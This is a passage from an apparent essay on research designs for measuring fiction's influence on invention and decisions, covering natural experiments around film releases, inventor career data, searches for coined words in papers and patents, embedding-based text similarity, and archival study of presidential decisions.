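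Researchers can use release dates to measure effects of fiction that appear quickly. Stefano DellaVigna and Gordon Dahl compared weekends when violent films drew large audiences with weekends when they drew small ones. They found fewer assaults on the evenings when more people were watching, probably because some potential attackers were in the cinema. A similar study could compare online searches for home robots in two countries where a robot film opened two weeks apart. It could not detect the film's influence on an invention that took twenty years to develop, because by then both countries would have had the film for almost equally long.

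### Following children into careers

The best model for studying fiction's influence on careers is a study of inventors that does not involve fiction. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records and followed many of them from childhood. Children who grew up among inventors were more likely to become inventors, and in the same fields. Among people who later lived in Boston, for example, those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, in medical devices.

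This is good evidence that exposure matters, because a general advantage such as better schools would not explain why children entered one field rather than another. Girls were also more likely to patent in a field if they grew up near women who had patented in it, but growing up near male inventors made no such difference.

Researchers could look for the same patterns with fiction. They could compare people who were ten when *Star Trek* repeats reached their town with people from the same town who were twenty. If the show influenced careers, the younger group should later have more patents in spacecraft and communications but not in textiles. A general improvement in local schools would raise patenting in all three fields.

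If two children in a thousand become inventors and a series raises that number by a tenth, the study would need about 820,000 children in each group to detect the change reliably. It would have to use administrative records such as tax and patent files, because no questionnaire could cover so many people. Even then, it would measure the increase in inventors but not in inventions.

### Tracing words and passages

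Searching for a coined word shows where a story's vocabulary spread. For example, the English name of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, uses William Gibson's word "cyberspace", but the name doesn't show that his novel changed what the regulator does.

Computers can search millions of documents for references to fiction, but people still have to read the results to judge its influence. The 2018 study *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* searched 5,812 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction for six spellings of "science fiction". The term appeared in 83 papers (1.4%). Of these, 31 mentioned it in irrelevant ways, such as quoting a volunteer who wanted science fiction books for children. Another 31 referred to science fiction only in general, and 21 named a particular work or author. The search would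 have missed any paper that discussed *Minority Report* without using the words "science fiction". In a related dissertation, *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), Jordan planned to combine such searches with close reading to judge the purpose of each reference and the level of influence behind it.

A better study would list a hundred terms coined in fiction in advance, including some that never caught on, and search for them in patents, papers and parliamentary records. Two readers would then sort each result into categories such as joke, illustration, or source of a problem that the document's writer was trying to solve. To estimate how much the search misses, the researchers could ask 500 randomly chosen inventors which stories, if any, had influenced a particular patent, and check how many of those stories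 the patent mentions. The answers would depend on memory, but the sample would include inventors who had no influence to report.

Newer software can look for similar ideas expressed in different words. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) presents a model that turns scientific publications and patents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The paper uses the model to study when knowledge passes from science to technology. Researchers could adapt the model to compare passages from novels with patents, but they would first have to check that it works on dialogue and description.

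Similarity in meaning between a novel and later patents is not evidence of influence, but a simple check is to compare the novel with patents filed in the ten years before and the ten years after its publication. If the earlier patents resemble the novel as much as the later ones do, the novel was probably part of an existing trend. Influence becomes more plausible if the resemblance increases sharply after publication, and by more than patents' resemblance to popular science articles from the same year. This check would miss stories that motivated someone to build something but didn't provide a design.

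### Reconstructing decisions

Historians can explain a single decision, which none of the statistical designs can do. They need documents from the time of the decision, because memories can be as unreliable as those of Howell's Edinburgh viewers.

The useful documents show what someone planned before encountering a story, when they encountered it, and what they did differently afterwards. A diary entry about a film is weak evidence that the film influenced a policy if the memo ordering that policy has an earlier date. Rivals' decisions also help, because if a competitor who never saw the film made the same choice in the same month, the film was probably not needed to prompt it.

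Historians could also start with an audience instead of a famous case such as *WarGames*. A researcher could list every film Reagan watched at Camp David that shows a new weapon, an accident or a security failure, then search his diary, meeting notes and requests to officials for each film's subject in the month before he watched it and the month after. If, across all the films, Reagan asked about the subject more often in the month after than in the month before, that would be evidence of a general effect.

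The White House is unusual in keeping such complete records. Most companies destroy old emails or keep them private, and an engineer who gets an idea from a comic book may never write it down. Researchers would therefore learn more from archives about presidents and large government programmes than about the small firms where a story might matter most. A company could ask its designers to note their sources at the start of each project, before anyone knows whether it will succeed.
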